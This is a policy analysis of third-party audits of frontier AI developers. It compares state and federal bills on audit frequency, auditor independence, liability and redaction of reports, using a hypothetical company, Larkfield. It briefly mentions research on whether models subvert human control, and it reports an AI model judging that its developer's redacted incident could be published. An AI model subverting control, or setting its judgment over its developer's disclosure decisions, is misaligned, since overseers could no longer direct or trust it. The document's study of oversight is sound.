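An auditor who arrives in January to examine the previous year will find some decisions that are 12 months old. Larkfield makes a decision under its framework about every nine days, so a faulty procedure could affect dozens of decisions before anyone outside the company noticed. At a company that revises its tests as often as OpenAI has, a yearly auditor would also spend part of the visit examining tests the company had already replaced.

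| Schedule | Where it appears | Longest wait before an auditor looks at a decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Illinois law | About 12 months | Companies change faster than this |
| Twice yearly, plus on request | Great American AI Act | About 6 months, less if the regulator asks | More cost and staff fatigue |
| After a release or incident | An option in the research literature | Days or weeks, if the event triggers a review | Someone has to report the event |
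| Continuous, by resident evaluators | Amodei's plan, ASSURE Act | Almost none | Needs many skilled people, who may grow close to the company |

Auditing twice a year would let Larkfield's auditor find a breach sooner, but would not by itself make finding one much more likely. If the auditor examines 10 of the 20 decisions in each half of the year, the chance of finding at least one of the three breaches is 88 or 89 percent, about the same as when examining 20 decisions in a single yearly audit. But the auditor could find a breach from February in July rather than the following January, while Larkfield still has time to correct the procedure.

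The federal draft would also let the head of the Commerce Department's AI center request an extra audit at any time, as DLA Piper notes. The regulator could use this power after an incident or a whistleblower's report. The audit clause in Illinois's engrossed bill requires only the yearly audit.

Reviews triggered by events let auditors spend their time where the risk has changed. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a large increase in capability, new tools or permissions for a model, changes to monitoring, a serious incident or the failure of a safeguard. Staff tend to behave better when they expect a review, which makes yearly audits less informative. Homewood and colleagues point out that this tendency is useful when the review coincides with a major release, because staff are then most careful when it matters most. But companies will resist a review that could delay a release.

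Many triggers are visible only inside the company, so the auditor may never hear of them. The ASSURE Act would reduce this problem for incidents. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill would cover events such as the Hugging Face attack and require a report within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The bill would not help with less visible changes, such as a team giving its AI agents wider permissions.

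Unannounced visits, which nuclear and food inspectors use, are another way to see a company under ordinary conditions. A visit with no notice is awkward at an AI company because security staff have to vet the visitors, prepare devices and arrange access. The company could vet a pool of auditors in advance and let them choose the date.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company avoid most questions of timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team. Charnock and colleagues report that the team would have desks, company laptops, "ongoing access" and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise soon afterward. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that included evaluators inside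 AI companies. The ASSURE Act would make them compulsory for large developers in California. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that the act would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, so the law would cover more models.

The case for residents is strongest for risks from internal use. A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. During that time, staff keep changing what the model can access and how they monitor it. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A resident could ask about a change in permissions the day it happens, and check a month later whether a promised fix still works.

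Homewood and colleagues recommended yearly reviews in 2025, even in their comprehensive version, because the benefits of doing more might not justify the cost. A year later, Charnock and colleagues argued that continuous assessment is probably already justified and called for public reports at least every three months. They differ partly because Charnock and colleagues are concerned with whether a company's monitoring covers thousands of AI agents, which can change in an afternoon, while a company's adherence to its written framework may be stable enough to check once a year.

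A yearly audit would still be useful at a company with residents. Residents follow events as they happen, and without the audit, perhaps nobody would judge whether the company complied over the whole year. Residents may also come to see the company's habits as normal. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the residents' findings be reviewed periodically by peers from outside the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to host several evaluation organizations with different expertise. A yearly auditor could use the residents' records to check that the list of decisions is complete, and then draw an independent sample from it.

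So far, the arrangements are small. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. These questions cover only part of a safety framework. Placing a team of this size at each of the six companies in the White House accord would take 36 evaluators.

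### Cost and the burden on staff

A large frontier developer can probably afford the auditor's fee more easily than it can spare the time of a few key people. Managers negotiate the audit's terms, lawyers review documents, and engineers explain systems that only they understand. These engineers are often also responsible for making the next release safe.

The sampling figures help in deciding when more checking is worthwhile. Suppose checking each decision takes two days of an auditor's time and half a day of Larkfield's. Checking 20 decisions instead of 10 adds 20 auditor days and 5 staff days, and raises the chance of finding one of three breaches from 59 to 88 percent. Checking 30 instead of 20 adds the same amount of time but raises the chance by only 11 points. The auditor would probably learn more by using that time to repeat an important test.

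Companies can reduce the burden by appointing one person to coordinate requests, holding a joint meeting at the start and doing an internal review first, as Homewood and colleagues suggest. An internal review is useful if it leads Larkfield to fix its procedures, but it also gives staff a chance to tidy up old records, so the auditor should ask for documents with their editing history. Testing live systems adds another burden. A simulated attack can set off real alarms, so the company needs a way to label the auditor's activity without alerting the staff whose response the auditor is testing.

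Interviews also burden employees, who may fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or hold shares that would lose value after a bad report. Private interviews and anonymous surveys can help, and some employees will tell an outsider what they have not told their managers. But if resident auditors observe staff constantly, staff may move difficult conversations to places where the auditors cannot observe them.

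Incidents also disrupt companies' work. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI reported that it had temporarily slowed model development after the Hugging Face breach, and that this greatly set back its research. Nobody can know whether an audit would have prevented that, but a few weeks of engineers' time seems more reasonable in comparison. Audits may be a heavier burden for evaluation organizations, which are few and small and would have to take specialists away from testing models before release.

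## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

Suppose Larkfield picks its own auditor each January and pays $1 million for the audit. The auditor must decide whether connecting an in-house model to the internet without tests was a material deviation. Larkfield will probably hire the same firm again if the auditor calls the breach minor. A finding that it was material must be published, and Larkfield may then look for a more accommodating firm. Reporting the breach accurately could therefore cost the auditor four more years of work, worth $4 million.

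This conflict of interest can arise without a bribe. Before signing a contract, Larkfield could ask three firms how they would interpret "appropriate safeguards," then hire the one that would accept any safeguards the head of safety sincerely believed were appropriate. That firm would give its honest opinion, but Larkfield would have hired it because of that opinion.

Concern for their reputation pushes auditors to be strict. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving those accounts. That risk is probably a weaker restraint in AI safety, because a lenient auditor could work for decades before a catastrophe exposed the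 mistake.

The laws and proposals differ in how much control their remedies take away from the company. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, would take away the most.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor | Who can bar a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| AB 1405 (California) | Client | Client | State agency, by removing the auditor from a registry |
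| SB 813 (California) | Client | Client | State agency, but only from using the state's designation |
| Great American AI Act | Developer, from a list of license holders | Developer | Commerce Department, by revoking the license |
| ARI blueprint, final phase | Developer chooses one, government assigns another | A fund run by the regulator, with developers' money | Government, by withdrawing accreditation |

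### Rules about financial ties

The law enacted in Illinois lets a developer choose its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

These rules ban the crudest arrangements, such as a bonus for a clean report. They do little about the pressure created by the $4 million in future fees, because Larkfield can replace its auditor every year without giving a reason.

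The law also doesn't define "financial interest." Owning shares clearly counts, but a consulting contract might not. An accounting firm that earns $10 million a year advising a developer on other matters has far more to lose than its audit fee. Evaluation organizations can also depend on developers, even if they charge them nothing. METR, for example, relies on developers for model access and computing credits.

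The engrossed bill penalizes only developers. This gives Larkfield some reason to avoid an obviously conflicted auditor, whose audit might not count as independent, but an auditor who does careless work faces no penalty under the bill.

### Registries, designations and licenses

Under California's AB 1405, from January 1, 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), prohibits any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. This ban is broader than the Illinois rule and would probably cover the $10 million consulting contract.

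The law also bars auditors from reviewing their own work, so a firm that designed Larkfield's filter could not later audit it. A firm may not assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited work at the company in the previous 12 months. Its staff may not seek or accept a job at the company while working on the audit. An earlier version extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version does not, so an auditor could apply for a job at Larkfield as soon as the audit ends.

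To register, a firm submits its qualifications, the standards it uses and a short description of its services, and the agency publishes them without testing the firm's competence. The law requires a competent team for each audit, but the agency would normally look into this only after someone complained. It can then remove the firm from the register, after giving it a chance to respond or correct the problem. The law also protects auditors' employees who report misconduct, which is useful because they are the people most likely to know if a manager softened a finding.

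Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplication, but the board may have to judge whether an accountant properly checked a filter for dangerous biology questions.

The registry will open a year after Illinois's audit requirement begins. It covers audits of controls needed to comply with "state law," presumably California's, so a firm that audits only for Illinois may not have to register.

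SB 813's designation is more selective. According to the enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and can reach conclusions free from the client's control. Designated auditors may charge only "reasonable market rates," which makes it harder to reward a friendly auditor with an inflated fee. They must also report relevant changes in their funding each year. In its procedures for suspending a designation, the agency must consider conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. But an auditor who loses the designation can still work for clients that don't require it.

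A federal license would matter more, because the Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor. According to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Department's AI center could revoke a license for a material failure of independence, obsolete methods or noncompliance. The rule on obsolete methods suits AI auditing because tests go out of date within months. An auditor that lost its license would lose every large developer as a client, which could easily outweigh $4 million from Larkfield. The threat of revocation would deter leniency only if the center examined audits closely enough to notice it.

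Anthropic's draft federal bill would not require evaluators to have a license. The company circulated the draft confidentially in Congress until Politico published it in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a clause that would override some state laws, which it said was "not precise enough."

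In June, Anthropic had suggested that the government explore licensing evaluators and provide public or pooled funding for them, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. If evaluators didn't need licenses, small research groups could start work without waiting for a new office's approval, and officials could not silence a critical evaluator by withholding a license. But no regulator could stop a careless evaluator from taking more jobs. Under the June proposal, evaluators would publish their reviews and could criticize the company's conduct, so readers might punish bad work, though they can't easily tell what an evaluator chose to overlook.

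### Pooled payment and assigned auditors

A developer can influence its auditor by choosing the firm and by controlling its payment. Pooled funding addresses the second problem by having developers pay into a common fund, from which a regulator pays the auditors. If six developers each paid in $1 million, the regulator could pay six auditors a fixed fee, and Larkfield could no longer delay its auditor's payment during a dispute over a finding. But if Larkfield chose the firm, the auditor would still worry about being rehired the next year.

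The engrossed Illinois bill already contains part of what an audit fund would need. It has the state's emergency management agency charge each large frontier developer a share of the cost of administering the law. Legislators could extend the charge to cover audits.

The ARI blueprint combines pooled payment with government assignment of auditors. Government examiners would do all the work at first, because ARI believes that "no healthy IVO market exists today." In the second phase, the developer would also choose an accredited IVO for each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. In the third phase, a second IVO, assigned by the government, would replace the government's examiners for most of this work. An area would move to private auditors only after an official certified, using fixed criteria, that enough of them were available.

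These auditors would check only compliance. Government would always judge adequacy itself, because that judgment affects public policy. It would also continue to do some compliance examinations in every area so that its staff kept their skills. ARI would also limit the share of an auditor's revenue from any one developer, rotate both private and government teams, and restrict moves between examiners and the companies they examine.

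Using two auditors helps the regulator spot leniency. If Larkfield's chosen auditor found nothing important and the assigned auditor reported the internet breach, the difference would trigger a review, and an auditor who had acted in bad faith could lose accreditation. The arrangement is expensive, since with five areas of risk each developer could face ten examinations in a cycle.

Letting the government assign auditors also creates a risk of political influence. ARI itself writes that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria." An official with similar discretion over audits could send a friendly auditor to one company and a hostile one to another. Choosing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms would reduce this risk. A company could still object to a firm by showing a specific conflict of interest.

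### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For the other half, the experiment changed the system in several ways:

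- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was about 59 percent. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

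The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the usual system. The average effect was modest, but most of it came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator. Truthful reports probably helped because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Back-checks were probably important, because an auditor with a fixed fee and no fear of losing the client has little reason to lie, but also little reason to measure carefully.

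### What carries over to AI companies

Under the Illinois law, the company both chooses and pays its auditor, the two features of the Gujarat system that seem to have done the most damage. The law's ban on result-based fees might not have helped in Gujarat, because a plant could reward a lenient auditor by hiring the same one again. The Gujarat results are a good reason to try assignment, pooled payment and back-checks together in AI.

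Back-checks suit compliance audits well, because two auditors with the same records should usually agree. They suit adequacy audits less well, because there is no measurement to compare with a legal limit, as there is for smokestack emissions. If a regulator cut adequacy auditors' pay for disagreeing with the back-checker, the auditors would learn to give conventional opinions.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, while a frontier audit law might cover six to ten developers. If a regulator barred auditors from earning more than 20 percent of their revenue from one developer, a specialist that did only frontier audits would need at least five clients, which could be most of the market. A strict revenue cap could therefore exclude specialists. A large accounting firm would meet the cap easily but would be more likely to sell the same developers other services, so a strict ban on other business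 could exclude it. ARI recommends adjusting the cap to the size of the market, which would probably mean a loose cap at first.

Random assignment is also less effective in a small market. If only four firms are qualified, the firm that audits Larkfield this year has a one-in-four chance of being assigned to it again next year. Its staff may hope to work for one of the developers eventually. Assignment still prevents Larkfield from dropping a strict auditor, but it can't make auditors as independent of the companies as they would be in a large market.

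Finally, nobody can measure a fall in catastrophic risk the way the researchers measured pollution. Regulators could find out whether auditors became more truthful by comparing audit reports with back-checks, but they would have to judge indirectly whether the companies became safer.

### Supervising the auditors

American public companies still pay their own financial auditors, and the law relies on a supervisor to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Congress created that supervisor, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002, after Enron collapsed. The board registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects a selection of audits and can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. Fees from public companies and brokers fund it. Supervision reduces the problem but does not remove it, and PCAOB inspectors still find deficient audits.

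ARI's blueprint would have the federal regulator inspect AI auditors in a similar way. Suppose Larkfield's auditor examined 10 decisions and wrongly approved 3 of them. An inspector who rechecked 2 of the 10 at random would have a 53 percent chance of finding at least one error. Rechecking 4 would raise the chance to 83 percent. Rechecking a sample costs much less than repeating the audit, and an auditor who doesn't know which decisions will be rechecked has a reason to be careful with all of them.

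An inspector who sees the work of several audit firms can also compare how strict they are. One firm might treat repeated late approvals as a material deviation, while another calls them a minor administrative problem. The supervisor could then issue guidance, so that a developer would gain less by looking for an auditor with a favorable interpretation.

Inspecting an auditor's work requires access to the evidence behind it. AB 1405 makes registered auditors keep the documents that support their results for at least 10 years. In Illinois, a developer may forbid its auditor to keep materials, and the audit clause gives no public body the power to inspect an auditor's work. If Illinois added a supervisor for auditors, that supervisor would need its own right to see the evidence at the developer's offices.

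A new board to supervise fewer than ten audits a year would be hard to justify, but a small team in an existing agency could do the work. The team would need people who know how to audit and people who can rerun a model evaluation. Its funding and leadership would also need to be separate from those of any office that promotes the AI industry, or the conflict of interest would move from the auditor to the supervisor.

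### Should auditors be liable for mistakes?

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Great American AI Act would make licensed auditors immune from claims over losses caused by an AI model they had audited. If the model caused a disaster, the victims could not sue the auditor for missing the danger.

The first argument for immunity is that damages could far exceed an auditor's fees. If a court held an auditor responsible for 1 percent of the damage from a $1 billion catastrophe, the auditor would owe $10 million, or ten years of fees from Larkfield. Insurers might refuse to cover such a risk, and small evaluation organizations could decide not to offer audits. Fear of lawsuits could also make auditors write vague reports full of disclaimers.

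But an auditor with legal immunity could skip half the promised tests and owe the victims nothing. Revoking its license would punish the auditor without compensating anyone, and a regulator with only three or four auditors to choose from might hesitate to lose one. ARI argues that auditors should not have immunity when the public depends on their work. It would accept limited protection early on, while government examiners check the same things, and reduce it as private auditors take over.

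A compromise could distinguish mistakes of judgment from failures to do the work. An auditor who ran reasonable tests but missed a new kind of attack would owe nothing. One who negligently skipped a promised test would owe damages up to a fixed multiple of the fee, so insurers could price the risk. The law would not cap damages for fraud. Auditors would also need protection from suits by developers unhappy with an honest finding, because even a weak lawsuit from a large company could ruin a small auditor.

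The auditor's liability should also stay separate from the developer's. Under ARI's blueprint, passing an examination would never give a developer immunity or a presumption that it had acted lawfully. If it did, a lenient audit would be more valuable to the developer, and the auditor would face more pressure to provide one.

### Whether enough qualified auditors exist

Trade associations argue that California is regulating a profession that barely exists. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, opposed SB 813 in August as "premature." It objected that the bill did not require auditors to have a minimum level of experience, a record of similar work, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods, so a state designation might give unproven firms credibility with customers and courts. The group wanted legislators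 to decide first which uses of AI need outside verification, and to rely on international standards bodies, which have published more than 20 AI standards.

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations made a similar argument against AB 1405. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they wanted auditors to have professional certification, face legal consequences for misconduct and protect confidential information. They also said the field lacked the resources for complex audits. A licensing system could meet most of their conditions, so these are a better argument for regulating auditors carefully than for not regulating them.

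The Business Software Alliance would rather have companies run risk management programs and assess the impact of their own systems. Both are useful, but frontier developers already assess themselves under the safety framework laws, and outsiders can't check the results. OpenAI viewed the California laws more favorably than its trade association did. The company would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but called the state laws a step in the right direction, according to CIO Dive.

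Supporters of audits reply that a mandate with a delayed start will create the missing profession, because firms have little reason to hire specialists until they know when companies will have to buy audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gave the field about a year and a half to build expertise. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, described the registry as preparation in case a later law required audits. Virginia's legislature has told a commission to study licensing for AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition.

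Auditing frontier developers would require few people. If ten developers each needed a team of eight for three months a year, the work would take 20 person-years annually. But the few dozen people needed are in short supply, since their skills are rare and AI companies also want to hire them. Accounting firms have staff who can sample records and document findings, and evaluation organizations have staff who can test models. Joint teams could start sooner than either kind of organization could learn the other's work.

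A deadline will probably produce firms willing to sell audits, but it won't ensure that they do them well. Illinois requires auditors to be competent, but nobody approves them in advance, and the audit clause makes no exception if qualified firms are unavailable. Developers might hire whoever is available in January 2028. The mandate is more likely to produce a competent profession if the state uses 2027 to set minimum qualifications, watch trial audits and decide who will inspect the auditors' work.

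ARI's plan to begin with government examiners avoids depending on a private market, but the government would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists. The Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI center from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay critical technical experts above the normal federal scale. The money could fund a few dozen examiners, but the center would have many other duties and AI companies could still offer higher pay.

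## What the audit report contains and who reads it

Most people will learn about Larkfield's audit only from the auditor's report, and often only from the part the company publishes. How much they learn depends on what the auditor has to include and who can edit the report afterward.

### What Illinois requires

The enacted Illinois law, published by the Illinois General Assembly, keeps the audit clause of the engrossed bill, so the audit still does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection. The audit report must contain seven things, shown here with invented entries for Larkfield.

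| Required content | Larkfield's report might state |
|---|---|
| Whether the company substantially complied | It did, with one exception |
| Material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations | In June, a manager waived the required tests to meet a deadline and connected an in-house model to the internet. Network staff should block such connections until they have seen the test results |
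| A detailed assessment of internal controls, including the power of senior staff | The head of safety can stop a release but not a change to an in-house model |
| The people involved in the audit | Two accountants and three model testers |
| Procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts | One tester used to work for a Larkfield supplier and did not review that supplier's software |
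| The methodology and the information reviewed | 10 of 40 decisions, including 6 that looked risky |
| The lead auditor's signature, certifying the results | A named person |

The recommendations are meant only to improve the company's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance." For example, an auditor can recommend that someone check the test results before a model goes online. The law doesn't require advice on how to strengthen a weak filter.

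The auditor only has to describe material deviations, so Larkfield's late approval in February and its outdated test results in October might not appear in the report. If the company changed auditors every year, three firms could each find one late approval, call it minor and leave it out, and nobody would see the pattern. Including a short list of minor deviations in each report would prevent this with almost no extra work.

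The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part of the report for predicting future breaches. If the head of safety still can't stop changes to in-house models, another team could repeat the June breach next year.

A lead auditor in Illinois certifies less than the signer of an adequacy report would under the FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. That signer would certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the auditor was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the work followed federal rules. In Illinois, a lead auditor could truthfully certify the results of a very narrow audit.

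### The forms an opinion can take

Financial auditors normally give one of four opinions. In this context, a "qualified" opinion is one with a reservation.

| Opinion | Meaning | When Larkfield would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The company complied in all material respects | The auditor found only minor lapses |
| Qualified | The company complied except in a stated respect | The June breach was serious but isolated |
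| Adverse | The company did not comply | Staff regularly put in-house models online without tests |
| Unable to conclude | The auditor lacked the evidence to decide | Larkfield withheld its records of in-house models |

The Illinois law does not use these categories. It requires "a description of whether" the company substantially complied, along with any material deviations, so an auditor could in effect give a clean, qualified or adverse opinion. The fourth category, "unable to conclude," fits less easily. Auditors who read the clause as requiring a yes or no may feel pressure to guess when evidence is missing. The state could clarify in guidance that "unable to conclude" is acceptable if the auditor explains what was missing.

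Readers learn little from the verdict alone. Nearly all listed American companies receive clean opinions on their accounts, and since 2019 auditors of the larger ones have also had to describe the judgments they found most difficult. If one auditor checked 10 of Larkfield's decisions and another checked 30, both could issue a clean opinion, and readers could tell only from the methodology section that the second deserves more trust.

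Stating the grounds matters even more for an adequacy opinion. Both federal texts define mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One model could therefore receive a favorable opinion because it is nearly harmless, and another because it is dangerous but might speed up the search for new medicines. A reader who disagrees about the value of the medicines needs to see what benefits and risks the auditor weighed.

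The Great American AI Act, the earlier discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a separate assessment for each category of catastrophic risk, such as weapons or loss of control. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, so an auditor could give one overall judgment in which good protection against cyberattacks obscures poor protection against biological weapons.

### From the auditor's notes to the public

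Under the Illinois law, the auditor's findings pass through the company before anyone else sees them. The table shows the June breach at each stage, with invented details.

| Document | What it contains about the breach | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's working papers | Server logs showing 19 days online, the manager's emails, interview notes | — |
| Full report, which goes to Larkfield | A manager waived the tests to meet a deadline, and the model was online for 19 days | The emails, and the auditor's doubts about the manager's account |
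| Redacted report, which goes to the state and the public | Staff did not run required tests before a change to an in-house model | The internet connection, the 19 days and the deadline |
| Larkfield's summary for the public | The company substantially complied and has corrected one deviation | What the deviation was |

Larkfield could argue that the redactions protect its cybersecurity, because the passage describes how its models connect to outside networks. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of days or the reason for the waiver, but removing them makes a serious breach look like a missed formality.

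The law does not specify who inside the company should receive the full report, so it could go straight to the manager who waived the tests. Financial auditors of American public companies report to a committee of the board. A similar rule for AI audits would give directors the unredacted findings.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish the summary and the redacted version, and send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If these officials request the report, they are entitled only to a redacted copy. But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to obtain some. A company could hand one over voluntarily, and the Attorney General could probably subpoena one during an investigation. However, the Attorney General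 would need a reason to investigate, and the evidence that would provide one may be redacted.

As in California and New York, the company must describe and justify its redactions. It must also keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years. If it removed too much, the Attorney General could argue that it had failed to publish a "compliant document" and seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for a later one. The auditor has no formal role at this stage. The following year's auditor could review the redactions, but by then the report would be a year old.

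### Reporting directly to the regulator

The Great American AI Act would have the auditor submit the report to the Commerce Department's AI center. The company would file its own account within 30 days, including a summary of the main findings, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation or omission. Officials could compare the two documents to see what the company had played down.

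The public might see neither of them, because the draft exempts audit reports from the Freedom of Information Act and its audit section doesn't require anyone to publish them. Federal officials would know far more than the Illinois agency does, but the public would know less than it does in Illinois.

The later FRONTIER Act would add a publication requirement. The auditor would send an adequacy report to the regulator and the company at the same time, and the company would publish a redacted version within 30 days. Compliance reports would go to the company first, as in Illinois, but if the company redacted a report, it would also have to send the regulator an unredacted copy. This would close the largest gap in the Illinois procedure.

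| | Who receives the full findings | What the public receives | Who can check the redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Company | Summary and redacted report | Next year's auditor |
| Great American AI Act | Regulator; company files its own account | Nothing required | — |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Company, then regulator | Summary and redacted report | Regulator, by comparing the two copies |
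| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Regulator and company together | Summary and redacted report | Regulator, through a formal review |
| Anthropic's proposal | Evaluator publishes them, without confidential details | The evaluator's own review | The evaluator, in public |

### Anthropic's proposal for published reviews

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed to governments that the outside evaluator, not the company, should publish the findings. Each large developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, estimating the danger that remains after safeguards from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models, and question the company about them.

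The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report, including whether the redactions concealed anything material. The evaluator could not disclose confidential information, such as a model's design or size. Beyond that, the company generally could not restrict what the evaluator published.

Suppose Larkfield rates its biological risk as very low and blacks out two pages of test results. Without disclosing the pages, the evaluator could tell readers that the results contradict the company's rating and that the risk is moderate, while agreeing that the pages should stay secret because they would help an attacker.

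The proposal also has a useful test for how much a company may redact. A reader of the public version should be able to reach a conclusion about the overall level of risk similar to that of someone with all the company's information. Larkfield's report would fail this test even though each redaction was justified on its own.

Under Anthropic's plan, companies would still certify their own compliance with their frameworks every year, so the plan would not replace a compliance audit. The June breach might never become known unless the evaluator thought it affected one of the risk estimates. The proposal also does not specify who would decide whether a sentence in a review disclosed confidential information, so a company could contest an embarrassing passage by claiming it was confidential.

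Anthropic's own commitments are narrower than what it wants governments to require. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July promises an outside review when a risk report both covers a model that can largely automate AI research and is "significantly redacted." Anthropic's leadership judges whether a report meets these conditions. The company calls outside review an experiment because the field has no established organizations or procedures for it. It also shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

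Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can also demand a review. It had not done so when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a risk report from which the company had redacted an incident. Anthropic's model, Claude, had read about the incident, judged it important and concluded that the company could publish it in some form. An outside reviewer could have determined whether Claude was right, which readers of the public version can't do.

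### Whether publication makes companies guarded

The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practice. It says the findings could also become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and advises companies to review how legal privilege applies to their audits.

Audits are meant largely to help regulators find failures, so the first warning is a weak objection. The second is more serious because the Illinois law, although it does not let private individuals sue under it, preserves their rights under other laws. Suppose auditors report in 2028 that Larkfield's filter doesn't cover business customers, and in 2029 someone uses a business account to plan an attack. The victims could use the report to argue that Larkfield knew about the gap and was negligent.

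Larkfield's lawyers might respond by telling staff to keep their doubts out of emails and to answer the auditor's questions as narrowly as possible. They could also run internal safety reviews themselves, so that attorney-client privilege might keep the results out of court. The Illinois law does not mention privilege, so Larkfield might withhold those reviews from the auditor as well. The audit would then discourage staff from keeping the honest records that the auditor needs.

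Keeping the report confidential would only partly solve this, because people who sue a company can usually demand relevant documents even if they aren't public. Publication mainly makes it more likely that someone will know enough to sue. A good report can also help the company, and Cooley itself lists proof of compliance and early discovery of weaknesses among the benefits of an audit. Cooley offers no data on whether audited companies become more guarded. Frontier developers already know that a court could see their internal emails, so an audit may not make them much more guarded.

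Legislators could reduce the risk by limiting how courts use the report. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the parties can prove the same facts in other ways. Illinois could likewise exclude the auditor's opinion while leaving the logs and emails available as evidence. That would make it easier for an auditor to write frankly, but it wouldn't reassure an engineer worried about the emails.

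Confidential reports have a different drawback. Under the Great American AI Act, customers and insurers might not be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one, and nobody outside government would know if officials ignored an alarming report. Reports that go only to a regulator can still change behavior if the regulator acts on them, as the Gujarat experiment suggests. But the public would have to trust the regulator, much as it now has to trust the companies.

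The fear of lawsuits justifies keeping interview notes and working papers confidential, because staff speak more freely if their names won't be published. It is a much weaker reason to hide the auditor's conclusion or the fact that a company broke its own rules.

### Two versions and a check on the redactions

The auditor could write a full report for the regulator and a shorter one for the public. The FRONTIER Act would allow a confidential annex to an adequacy report. The auditor could then put test questions or network diagrams in the annex and write public findings that make sense without them. If the company instead blacked out parts of a finished report, it might remove the sentence that explains why a finding matters.

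A fixed list of grounds for redaction prevents a company from withholding something merely because it is embarrassing. Illinois uses the same list as California and New York, including trade secrets and national security. Anthropic's policy lists similar grounds, but the list is explicitly incomplete. The FRONTIER Act has a fixed list, but one of its grounds is the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms," which are largely what an adequacy report is about. Larkfield could cite that ground to remove the whole account of how testers defeated its filter, although the bill would allow this only as far as "reasonably necessary."

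The bill's list for adequacy reports also covers personal information, which the Illinois list does not mention. The Illinois report must name everyone involved in the audit. Publishing the names helps outsiders look for conflicts of interest, but it also lets a foreign intelligence service learn who has recently seen a frontier developer's secrets. The state could receive all the names while the public version named only the lead auditor.

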